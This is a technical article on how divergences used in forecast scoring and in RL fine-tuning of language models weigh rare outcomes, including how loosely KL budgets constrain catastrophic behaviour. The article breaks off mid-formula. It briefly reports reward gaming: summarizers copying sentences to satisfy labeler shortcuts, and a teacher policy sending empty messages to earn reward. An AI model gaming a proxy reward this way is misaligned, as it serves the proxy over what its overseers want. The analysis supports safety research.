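# Tail sensitivity of the divergences used to score forecasts and regularize policies

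## Divergences, scores and penalties

A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Weather services, epidemiologists and prediction tournaments use divergences, often without naming them, to score probabilistic forecasts. Companies that train language models subtract a divergence from the reward to keep the trained model close to an earlier one. Divergences differ greatly in how much weight they put on rare events, so the choice of divergence can change which forecaster wins and whether a model counts as close to the original.

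### From a score to a divergence

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, such as "30% rain, 70% dry" rather than just "dry". A badly designed score encourages forecasters to misreport their beliefs. One example is the penalty |q − y|, where q is the forecast probability of rain and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, their expected penalty is 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q. This is smallest at q = 0, so they do better by forecasting no chance of rain than by reporting 30%.

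A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of the condition such a rule must satisfy. If S(q, y) is the penalty on forecast q when y happens, and S(q, p) is the average penalty when outcomes come from the true distribution p, the rule is proper if S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p.

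Every such rule yields a divergence by subtraction:

d(q, p) = S(q, p) − S(p, p).

The last term, the entropy of the rule, is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster receives, because the outcome is uncertain. The divergence is the part of the penalty that a forecaster could avoid with better knowledge.

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is (q − y)², where q is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Forecasting p gives an expected penalty of p(1 − p), so the divergence is the remaining term, (q − p)². A forecast of 20% when the true probability is 30% has a divergence of 0.01. With more than two outcomes, the divergence is the sum of the squared differences for each outcome.

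The log score is −log q(y), the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Subtracting the entropy of the true distribution p from the expected score leaves Σ p log(p/q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from truth to forecast. This divergence is about 0.028 for the same rain forecast.

Meteorologists mostly score forecasts of a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. The score is ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the observation y is at most x and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the event "at most x", integrated over all thresholds x. The corresponding divergence is ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, where G is the true cumulative distribution.

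Propriety guarantees that, in the long run, no forecaster outscores one who knows the truth. It doesn't determine how two forecasters rank when both are wrong, as they usually are. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that no choice of rule avoids this.

### The divergences and their formulas

In the table, p is the truth or the reference, and q is the forecast or the trained policy. An outcome's density ratio is the ratio of its two probabilities. Logarithms are natural, so KL is measured in nats. For continuous quantities, integrals of densities replace the sums. The last column applies each formula to the rain forecast, with p = 30% and q = 20%.

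| Divergence | Formula | In words | Rain example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) | The average log density ratio when outcomes come from the truth or reference | 0.028 |
| Reverse KL | KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p) | The average log density ratio when outcomes come from the forecast or policy | 0.026 |
| Total variation | max of p(A) − q(A) over all events A | The largest gap in probability that the two give to any event | 0.100 |
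| Squared Hellinger | 1 − Σ √(pq) | One minus the overlap, with overlap built from square roots of probabilities | 0.007 |
| Chi-squared | Σ (p − q)²/q | The variance of the ratio p/q when outcomes come from q | 0.063 |
| Rényi, order α | log(Σ p^α q^(1−α)) / (α − 1) | A family in which a higher α gives large ratios p/q more influence | 0.061 at α = 2; 0.405 at α = ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2 | The average KL from each distribution to their midpoint | 0.007 |
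| Wasserstein | min of E[distance(X, Y)] over all ways of pairing X from p with Y from q | The least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other | 0.100, with rain as 1 and dry as 0 |

Most of these are f-divergences, which are averages of the form Σ q f(p/q), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, list the main cases: f(t) = t log t gives forward KL, (t − 1)² gives chi-squared, and ½|t − 1| gives total variation. Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon are also f-divergences. Wasserstein is not, because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Shifting probability from 20 degrees to 21 adds little to the Wasserstein distance, while shifting the same amount from 20 to 40 adds a lot. An f-divergence does not take the distance between outcomes into account.

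*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) relates the Rényi family to several of the other divergences: order ½ is a function of the Hellinger distance, order 1 is KL, order 2 is log(1 + chi-squared), and order ∞ is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The value never falls as the order rises, so a bound at a high order is stronger than the same bound at a low one.

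Waghmare and Ziegel note that KL is the only f-divergence that comes from a proper scoring rule. This matters because p is never observed. A climate modeller, for example, can compare a model only with a finite list of temperatures. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) show in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* that divergences derived from proper scoring rules favour the true distribution at every sample size, while Hellinger and Wasserstein in general do so only as the sample size goes to infinity. Suppose the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and there is one observation. The expected Wasserstein distance from that observation is 1/3 for the true distribution but 1/4 for a forecast that puts all its probability on ½, so the narrower forecast scores better. In simulations, forecasts made of a few evenly spaced points also scored better than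 the true distribution with up to 25 observations, so Wasserstein distance favours forecasts that are too narrow.

The same flaw affects training. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) reports a small experiment in which gradient descent minimized the Wasserstein distance to one sample at a time. The result was further from the target, even when measured in Wasserstein distance, than the solution that minimizes KL. The paper's remedy is the Cramér distance, which is the divergence of the CRPS.

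### Which way round

KL, chi-squared and Rényi divergences depend on the order of the two distributions. Throughout, forward KL means KL(truth or reference ‖ forecast or policy) and reverse KL means KL(forecast or policy ‖ truth or reference), even where a cited paper uses the names differently. Many recent papers on language models use the same convention. For instance, *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) puts the fixed reference first in forward KL and the distribution being optimized first in reverse KL.

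The agreement is far from universal, and papers that use the same names may hold different distributions fixed. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) compares forward and reverse KL to a target built from the estimated values of actions rather than to an earlier model. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) write d(F, G) with the forecast F first, although the KL divergence it stands for has the truth first. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues mistakenly attribute KL with the forecast first to the log score, which yields KL with the truth first. When a finite sample replaces the truth, their printed formula is infinite if the model gives any probability to a category with no observations.

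Scale factors also vary. Van Erven and Harremoës define total variation as twice the quantity in the table. Gibbs and Su warn that some authors call the squared Hellinger distance "the Hellinger distance", and that the order of arguments in chi-squared varies by author. A reported value for any of these is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

### The penalty in training a language model

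A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, the model is called a policy, π(y|x), which is a rule for choosing actions at random. Here, each action is an answer. Training penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model that training started from.

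Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out the scheme in an early form. People saw four answers and picked the best. The researchers fitted a reward model r(x, y) to predict those choices, and then trained the policy on r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Averaged over the policy's own answers, this is the objective

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

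The divergence here is reverse KL because the average runs over answers from the trained policy. Other divergences can replace it, and the general form is expected reward minus β times the divergence.

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the exact optimal policy under the KL penalty as π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference produces two answers equally often and one has a reward 2 points higher, the optimal policy produces the higher-reward answer e² (about 7) times as often as the other at β = 1, and e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as often at β = 0.1.

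The penalty is meant to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, because the reward is only a proxy. When comparing four answers, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one summarization task. Their summarizers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A policy that pushes hard on such a reward may learn the labelers' shortcuts along with their preferences. In the style tasks, the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only style.

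*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward that training raises as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. Experimenters cannot observe V directly, so they usually check the result of training against a better but more expensive measure, the gold reward.

The penalty is common but not universal. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that report better performance without it (β = 0). *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* notes that some recent methods that train on verifiable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, drop the penalty to allow larger shifts. It also describes other work finding that a well-designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability. The penalty looks most dispensable when rewards are verifiable, perhaps because a checkable answer leaves less room for error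 in the reward.

### Three things called a tail

Writers on these subjects use "tail" for at least three different things, and arguments go wrong when one stands in for another.

In one sense, the tail is a set of rare outcomes, such as floods, market crashes, or answers that a model gives once in a million attempts. For a language model, the probability of a class of answers usually matters more than the probability of a single answer, because a single answer can be extremely improbable whether it is harmless or harmful. If each token of a 200-token answer has probability ½, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

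"Tail" can also mean the set of outcomes with an extreme density ratio. If the reference gives dangerous instructions once in a million answers and the policy gives them once in a thousand, the ratio of policy to reference is 1,000, even though such answers are rare under both. If the policy also gives them once in a million, the ratio is 1.

The last kind of tail consists of the very high scores in the distribution of scores that a reward model gives to the reference's answers. An answer can be in this tail whether or not the policy has begun to favour it.

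A distribution of numbers is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. It is light-tailed if that probability falls at least as fast as some exponential. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts adult heights, which are light-tailed, with city sizes, which are heavy-tailed. Heights cluster around a typical value, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average, while a few cities are thousands of times larger than an ordinary town.

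Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, grade tails by an exponent θ, where the probability of exceeding x falls roughly like exp(−x^θ). The bell curve has θ = 2, an exponential has θ = 1, and anything below 1 is heavy. Power laws, such as the distribution of city sizes, have heavier tails than any distribution on this scale. A reward model that scores texts of limited length has finitely many possible outputs, so it cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over the range they cover.

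The choice of divergence can change how forecasts rank. Buchweitz and colleagues give a simple case in which the true distribution is bell-shaped and two forecasts have the right mean, but one has double the true variance and the other has half. The wide forecast gets the better log score, and the narrow one gets the better CRPS. The choice can also change a conclusion about safety. If a developer has tested a reference model thoroughly and then reports that the trained policy lies within a few nats of it, readers may infer that the policy will behave much as the reference did. Whether that inference holds depends on which divergence the developer measured, in which direction, and on what the reward does at its extremes.

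## How each divergence treats a rare outcome

Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster gives it 0.01%. The forecast is off by less than one percentage point, but also by a factor of 100. Some divergences depend only on the gap in percentage points, while others depend heavily on the factor. When a divergence is used to regularize a policy, this distinction determines how far training may raise the rate of a behavior that is very rare under the reference policy.

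### A forecast a hundred times too low

With two outcomes, disaster and no disaster, each formula has two terms. Forward KL is

0.01 · log(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.9999) = 0.0461 − 0.0099 = 0.0362.

The first term comes from the 1% of occasions when the disaster happens and the forecaster's log score is worse by log 100, or about 4.6. The second comes from the other 99%, when the forecaster scores slightly better for having given disaster a lower probability.

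Reverse KL weights the logarithms by the forecast's probabilities instead:

0.0001 · log(0.0001/0.01) + 0.9999 · log(0.9999/0.99) = −0.00046 + 0.00995 = 0.0095.

The factor of 100 now has a weight of only 0.0001, so almost the whole value comes from the "no disaster" outcome.

Squared Hellinger is 1 − √(0.01 · 0.0001) − √(0.99 · 0.9999) = 1 − 0.0010 − 0.9949 = 0.0041. Chi-squared with the forecast in the denominator is 0.0099²/0.0001 + 0.0099²/0.9999 = 0.98. Total variation is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.0099, and the Brier score's divergence is the square of that difference, 0.0001. Wasserstein is 0.0099 times the distance D between the disaster and the ordinary outcome.

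These values are on different scales, so comparing 0.98 under one divergence with 0.036 under another is not very informative. For a fairer comparison, the last column of the table divides each value by the same divergence's value for an equal error on a coin flip, where the true probability is 50% and the forecast is 49.01%.

| Divergence | Forecast of 0.01% | Forecast goes to zero | Relative to the same error on a coin flip |
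|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, forecast in the denominator | 0.98 | infinite | 2,500 |
| Rényi of order ∞, truth over forecast | 4.6 | infinite | 230 |
| Forward KL | 0.036 | infinite | 185 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0041 | 0.0050 | 83 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0032 | 0.0035 | 66 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | 48 |
| Total variation | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 1 |
| Squared probability error | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
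| Wasserstein | 0.0099 · D | 0.0100 · D | 1, for equal D |

The expected log score penalizes this one forecast as much as 185 equal-sized errors on coin flips, while the expected Brier score penalizes it no more than one of them. The two scores can therefore rank the same forecasters differently.

Forward KL grows very slowly as the forecast approaches zero, and becomes infinite only at exactly zero. Each tenfold cut in the forecast adds only 0.01 · log 10, or 0.023, to forward KL, while chi-squared grows about tenfold. If the forecaster gives the disaster one chance in 100 million, forward KL is 0.13 and chi-squared is about 10,000.

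### The convex functions behind the numbers

Let t be the density ratio p/q. The rare outcome's contribution to an f-divergence is q · f(t), which equals p · f(t)/t. If p stays fixed while q shrinks to 0, t goes to infinity and the contribution approaches p times the limit of f(t)/t. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) calls this limit the maximal slope of f.

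Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged, because p and q both sum to one. We can therefore choose a version of f that is zero at t = 1 and, except for total variation, has zero slope there. Outcomes with nearly correct probabilities then contribute almost nothing. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the Jensen–Shannon function in this form, and the others can be converted to it with a line of algebra.

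| Divergence | f(t), with t = truth/forecast | f(t)/t for large t |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | grows like t |
| Forward KL | t log t − t + 1 | grows like log t |
| Reverse KL | t − 1 − log t | approaches 1 |
| Total variation | t − 1 if t > 1, otherwise 0 | approaches 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² | approaches ½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2)] | approaches ½ log 2, about 0.35 |

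Multiplying the finite slopes by the disaster's 1% probability gives 0.010, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.0035, which match the limits in the first table. Under these four divergences, the penalty for ruling out a possible disaster is at most about the disaster's true probability, however confident the forecast was.

The direction of KL matters because the divergence is large where the first distribution gives an outcome much more probability than the second does. Forward KL puts the true distribution first, so it is more sensitive to underestimated risks. Reverse KL is more sensitive to exaggerated ones. If a forecaster gives 1% to a disaster whose true probability is 0.01%, forward KL is 0.0095 and reverse KL is 0.036. In training, the concern is a policy that does something far more often than its reference does. Reverse KL is more sensitive to this because it puts the policy first.

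### A budget for departing from the reference

Suppose a reference model does something catastrophic in one answer per million, and a developer requires the trained policy to stay within a divergence of 0.1 of that model. How often could the policy do the same thing?

To limit how probable a policy can make a catastrophic answer, it is enough to sort the possible answers into two groups, catastrophic and all others. Merging outcomes never increases an f-divergence, so if the full divergence is at most 0.1, the divergence between the two-group distributions is too. This is the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz and colleagues use for the same purpose. A policy can reach the resulting limit by multiplying the probability of every catastrophic answer by one factor and that of every other answer by another, because merging the answers then leaves the divergence unchanged.

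Let r = 10⁻⁶ be the reference's rate and x the policy's. The limits follow from setting each divergence equal to 0.1.

- **Reverse KL:** x log(x/r) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − r)) = 0.1. This has no neat solution, but trying x = 0.012 gives 0.1127 − 0.0119 = 0.1008, and x = 0.0119 gives 0.0998. The limit is about 1.2%.
- **Forward KL:** the catastrophe's own term, r log(r/x), is about −0.00001 and hardly matters. What remains is −log(1 − x) = 0.1, so x = 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.
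- **Total variation:** x − r = 0.1, so x is 10%.
- **Squared Hellinger:** the term √(rx) is only about 0.0004. Without it, 1 − √(1 − x) = 0.1, so x = 1 − 0.9², or 19%.
- **Chi-squared, policy over reference:** (x − r)²/r is almost exactly 0.1, so x − r = √(10⁻⁷), and x is about 0.03%.
- **Rényi of order ∞, policy over reference:** log(x/r) = 0.1, so x is 1.105 times r.
- **Wasserstein:** (x − r) · D = 0.1, so x is about 0.1/D.

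The table adds two calculations. The first repeats the earlier one with a reference that is a thousand times safer. The second finds the budget that would limit the policy to one catastrophe per thousand answers when the reference's rate is one in a million.

| Divergence | Limit at 0.1, reference one in a million | Limit at 0.1, reference one in a billion | Budget for a limit of one in a thousand |
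|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 26% | 26% | 0.00034 |
| Squared Hellinger | 19% | 19% | 0.00047 |
| Total variation | 10% | 10% | 0.0010 |
| Forward KL | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0.0010 |
| Reverse KL | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.0059 |
| Chi-squared, policy over reference | 0.03% | 0.001% | 1.0 |
| Rényi of order ∞, policy over reference | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 in a billion | 6.9 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1/D | 0.1/D | 0.001 · D |

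The maximal slopes explain the pattern, where t is now the policy's probability divided by the reference's. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives these slopes as infinite for reverse KL, 1 for forward KL, and 2 for a version of Hellinger four times as large as the one used here. When the slope is finite, the catastrophe adds about x times the slope to the divergence, whatever r was. The catastrophe's rarity under the reference then gives no protection, and the limit would be almost the same if the reference never did the catastrophic thing.

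Under reverse KL, the penalty is roughly x log(x/r), where x and r are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give the rare answer. Because the penalty depends on r only logarithmically, making r a thousand times smaller lowers the limit on x only from 1.2% to 0.7%. Under chi-squared, the penalty is about x²/r, so the limit shrinks with the square root of r. Rényi divergence of order ∞ uses the largest ratio of policy to reference probability instead of an average, so a high ratio is penalized equally however rarely the policy produces the answer. How fast the penalty rises matters especially when rewards are heavy-tailed, since the reward for an extreme answer may then outweigh a very large penalty.

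*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defends reverse KL against total variation. It proves that a policy that maximizes reward within a total variation limit raises the probability, relative to the reference, only of reward-maximizing actions. This holds even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy, and it is a problem when the reward is flawed. Total variation penalizes every unit of probability moved equally, so the policy gains the most reward by moving as much as the limit allows to the highest-reward actions. Under reverse KL, the penalty for adding probability to an action rises with the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's.

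Cohen and colleagues also point out that an outcome impossible under the reference stays impossible under any policy with a finite reverse KL. However, language models normally give every token some probability, so few outcomes are strictly impossible. Cohen and colleagues say the penalty keeps very unlikely bad outcomes very unlikely, but this holds only for small KL budgets. In an experiment, they allowed a policy 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. Ten nats is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to 76%. Making it certain takes log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, which the 20-nat budget allows.

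A bound on the Rényi divergence of order ∞ gives the most direct assurance. If the divergence is at most k, the policy's probability of any event is at most e^k times the reference's. Copyright researchers have used this property to limit how often a model reproduces a protected work, using a model trained without that work as the reference. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) sets out the definition based on this bound and proves that a model can satisfy it and still enable verbatim copying, so a bound relative to a "safe" model is not a complete guarantee.

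*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) gives a similar bound for KL with the trained model first, but only if the log density ratio stays close to its average except with some probability δ, which is then added to the bound on the event's probability. In the catastrophe example, the log ratio is about 9.4 in the 1.2% of answers that are catastrophic and slightly below zero in the rest. The smallest useful δ is therefore 1.2%, the whole probability of the catastrophe, so the condition excludes policies like this one, for which an average is misleading.

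### When the distance between outcomes counts

Of the divergences in these tables, only Wasserstein depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose the disaster is a river 5 metres above its normal level. The Wasserstein distance between the truth and the forecast that gives 0.01% instead of 1% is 0.0099 × 5 metres, or about 5 centimetres. A forecast that puts every outcome 5 centimetres too high is just as far from the truth, though almost nobody planning flood defences would consider the two equally bad. The Cramér distance, the divergence of the CRPS, squares the gap in probability but not the distance in metres. This gives 0.0099² × 5, or about 0.0005, so missing a distant but improbable outcome adds even less.

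Raising distances to a higher power makes Wasserstein more sensitive to such cases. With squared distances, the missed flood contributes 0.0099 × 25, or about 0.25, compared with 0.0025 for the uniform 5-centimetre error. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, find the same tendency in symmetric distributions, where higher powers give more weight to differences in spread.

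For a language model, someone has to choose the distance, and a budget protects against harmful answers only as well as that distance matches harm. If the distance is the number of changed words, an answer that misplaces the decimal point in a drug dose is at distance 1 from the correct answer, and a budget of 0.1 lets the policy give it about 10% of the time. The same budget would let a harmless paraphrase that changes 50 words replace the original only 0.2% of the time.

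### Inequalities that run one way

A bound on one divergence often implies a bound on another. Pinsker's inequality states that KL, in either direction, is at least twice the square of total variation. Gibbs and Su attribute this inequality to Kullback (1967), and *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) notes that the version usually credited to Pinsker had a weaker constant.

Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for the 0.99-point error on a coin flip, where both sides are about 0.000196. For the same error on the disaster, forward KL is 185 times the bound, so the inequality gives a poor estimate for rare events. At a KL of 0.1, it allows the probability of any event to change by up to √(0.1/2), or 22 percentage points. The exact limits for the catastrophe were 9.5% under forward KL and 1.2% under reverse KL. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give refinements that take the reference's rate into account.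 These lower the reverse KL limit to 8.5% or 5.7%, still several times the exact 1.2%.

*TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for diffusion models, uses Pinsker's inequality to argue that a small forward KL protects the diversity of a model's outputs and that reverse KL offers no such guarantee. But the inequality bounds total variation, which is the same in both directions, so an equally small reverse KL gives the same bound. The bound also doesn't protect rare outputs. At a KL of 0.1 nats, it allows an output's probability to fall by 22 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out the complete loss of an output with a probability of 1%.

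Total variation gives no general upper bound on KL. If the forecast gives the disaster no chance, total variation is only 0.01 but forward KL is infinite. Gibbs and Su give a milder example with ten outcomes and a uniform target. One distribution puts 60% on a single outcome and 10% on each of four others, while a second puts 20% on each of five. Both have a total variation of 0.5 from the target, because total variation depends only on the total excess over the target, not on how that excess is spread. KL with the target as its second argument is 1.075 for the more concentrated distribution and 0.693 for the other.

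KL is also at least twice squared Hellinger. In the disaster example, that lower bound is 0.0081, close to the reverse KL of 0.0095 and far below the forward KL of 0.036. Squared Hellinger gives no upper bound on KL in general, because it never exceeds 1 and KL can be infinite. But if no density ratio exceeds R, a result in *Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* (2015) implies that KL is at most 2(2 + log R) times squared Hellinger. With R = 100, that upper bound is 0.054 for the disaster, not far above the true forward KL of 0.036. Hellinger and total variation bound each other without this condition, since total variation is at least squared Hellinger and at most √2 times the unsquared Hellinger distance.

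KL is at most log(1 + chi-squared), and hence at most chi-squared, when both take their arguments in the same order. But a small KL does not guarantee a small chi-squared when outcomes are rare. The policy that causes a catastrophe in 1.2% of answers has a reverse KL of 0.1 but a chi-squared of about 140. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) proves that KL is at least chi-squared times the smallest probability of any outcome under the second distribution. This lower bound weakens as that probability shrinks. Here the probability is one in a million, so the bound guarantees only that KL is at least 0.00014.

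Wasserstein distance is at most total variation times the greatest distance between two outcomes, a bound that is useful only if that greatest distance is finite. Gibbs and Su cite an example from Dudley (1989) in which a distribution moves a share 1/n of its probability to a distance n. As n grows, total variation goes to zero while Wasserstein distance stays at 1. Total variation can also be large when Wasserstein distance is small. If all the probability sits on one point and that point moves slightly, total variation is 1 however small the move, while Wasserstein distance is just the distance moved.

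### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

A mode is a peak of a distribution, such as one of several good ways to solve a problem. Textbooks call forward KL mass-covering because a model fitted with it spreads over all the modes, and reverse KL mode-seeking because the model tends to settle on one.

For example, suppose the target gives 49.5% probability to each of two good solutions, A and B, and 1% to nonsense. The model must be either broad, giving each of the three outcomes a third, or narrow, giving 98% to A and 1% to each of the others.

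| Model | Forward KL from the target | Reverse KL from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: one third each | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow: 98% on A | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Minimizing forward KL selects the broad model because the narrow one almost never produces B, whereas minimizing reverse KL selects the narrow model because the broad one produces nonsense a third of the time. The two divergences favor different models only because neither model can match the target exactly. A model that did would bring both divergences to zero.

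Descriptions of the two behaviours are often too strong. Reverse KL does penalize a model for dropping outcomes, because the lost probability moves to the surviving outcomes and raises their ratios. *TMPO* says that the model can collapse onto one mode "without penalty", but this follows only if we count the dropped outcomes alone, which contribute nothing to reverse KL. If the dropped outcomes have total probability s, reverse KL is at least −log(1 − s), so dropping one of two equal modes makes it at least log 2, or 0.69. A reverse KL of 0.1 still allows the model to drop a set of outcomes with a total probability of up to 9.5%.

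A finite forward KL keeps the probability of any outcome possible under the target from falling to zero, but it can still fall very close to zero. With a forward KL of 0.1, an outcome whose target probability is 1% can fall to about 1.7 in ten million. A few thousand samples would then be unlikely to include it.

Fitting a target is also different from penalizing departure from a reference. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that training with the usual penalty is equivalent to minimizing reverse KL to the optimal policy under that penalty, rather than to the reference. In this target, two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference, however small the penalty weight β is. When rewards differ even slightly, a small enough β concentrates the target on the highest-reward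 answers. A policy that matched such a target perfectly would look collapsed for a reason unrelated to the textbook explanation.

Researchers disagree about how much of the observed loss of diversity this explains. Li and colleagues blame the reverse KL penalty itself and write that its mode-seeking nature in theory forces the policy onto a single solution. This is wrong about the optimum, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the reference can produce. Kruszewski and colleagues instead argue that when rewards are 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the target at small β preserves the relative probabilities of all correct answers, but the reward term dominates the gradient and training can drive the policy to a few of them. Their claim is about the path training takes, so it has to be tested with experiments.

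A forward KL penalty leads to a different optimum again. Maximizing expected reward minus β · KL(π_ref‖π) gives

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ is at most 1 + β, so no answer falls below β/(1 + β) of its reference probability. At β = 0.1 every answer keeps at least a eleventh of its probability, whereas under the usual reverse KL penalty it could fall to 1/22,000 of it.

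The forward KL penalty protects against new behaviour much less well than the reverse KL penalty. Suppose a catastrophic answer with a reference rate of one in a million has a reward of 1 and all other answers have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the catastrophic answer 2.2% of the time under the reverse KL penalty and 90% of the time under the forward KL penalty. Developers have reason to choose forward KL if they want to preserve rare skills and reverse KL if they want to prevent rare disasters.

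The effect of forward KL also depends on which distribution it is meant to cover. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL to the new training data, so it trains the model to cover that data, not what the model could do before. In an illustration in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this pulls probability away from the model's old abilities, although the book notes that one might expect supervised fine-tuning to preserve them better than reinforcement learning does.

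### Equal budgets are not equally strict

A budget of 0.1 permits the catastrophe in about a quarter of answers under Jensen–Shannon and in 1.1 answers per million under Rényi of order ∞. If two divergences are tested at the same numerical budget and one appears safer, the only reason may be that its budget was tighter. Comparisons at equal values of β have the same problem, as the gap between 2.2% and 90% illustrates.

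No fixed conversion factor between the two budgets corrects for this. To cap the probability of the catastrophe at two in a million, the reverse KL budget has to be about 1.3 times the forward KL budget. The ratio is 6 for a cap of one in a thousand and 8 for a cap of 1.2%. Researchers can match budgets on the limit for a named event, on the average reward achieved, or on the value of some third divergence, and each method can favour a different divergence. A comparison is hard to interpret unless it states how it matched the budgets and, ideally, reports results over a range of them.

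Gibbs and Su illustrate how large the differences can be with a random process of n components, each with 2ⁿ possible values and all starting at zero. The process picks a component at random and redraws its value uniformly, on average once per step. It is close to uniform in total variation after at most about n log n steps. Getting close in KL takes twice that long, and getting close in chi-squared takes on the order of n² steps. The late steps remove a small and shrinking chance that some component still has its original value. That chance hardly affects total variation, but the density ratio at those outcomes is enormous.

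A KL budget for a language model also needs to specify whether it applies per token or to the whole answer. KL adds up over tokens, so 0.1 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 200 tokens, enough for a policy to always give an answer that the reference gives twice in a billion attempts. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total. In their experiment, a policy playing a teacher earned reward when a simulated student replied with positive sentiment, and it learned to send empty messages. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, the KL per token fell, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, because most of the KL came from the initial switch to silence.

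Averages over prompts can hide a similar concentration. An average of 0.1 nats over 1,000 prompts can come from a divergence of 100 nats on one prompt and zero on the rest.

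## Theorems on scoring: what a score can and cannot say about tails

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper score with finite expected values, some forecasts with badly wrong tails come arbitrarily close to the best possible expected score. No such score can therefore always expose a forecast with the wrong tail, even though some proper scores, such as the log score, penalize missed disasters heavily.

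### Properties of the far tail

A forecaster can report a single number, such as the mean, instead of a whole distribution. Under squared error, the expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster reports the true mean. A property of a distribution is elicitable if, for some penalty, reporting its true value is the only way to minimize the expected penalty. The mean and the quantiles are elicitable. The variance is not, but it equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so two elicitable numbers determine it.

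Properties of the far tail are much harder to elicit. Brehmer and Strokorb define a max-functional as a property T that satisfies

T(λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₀) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁))

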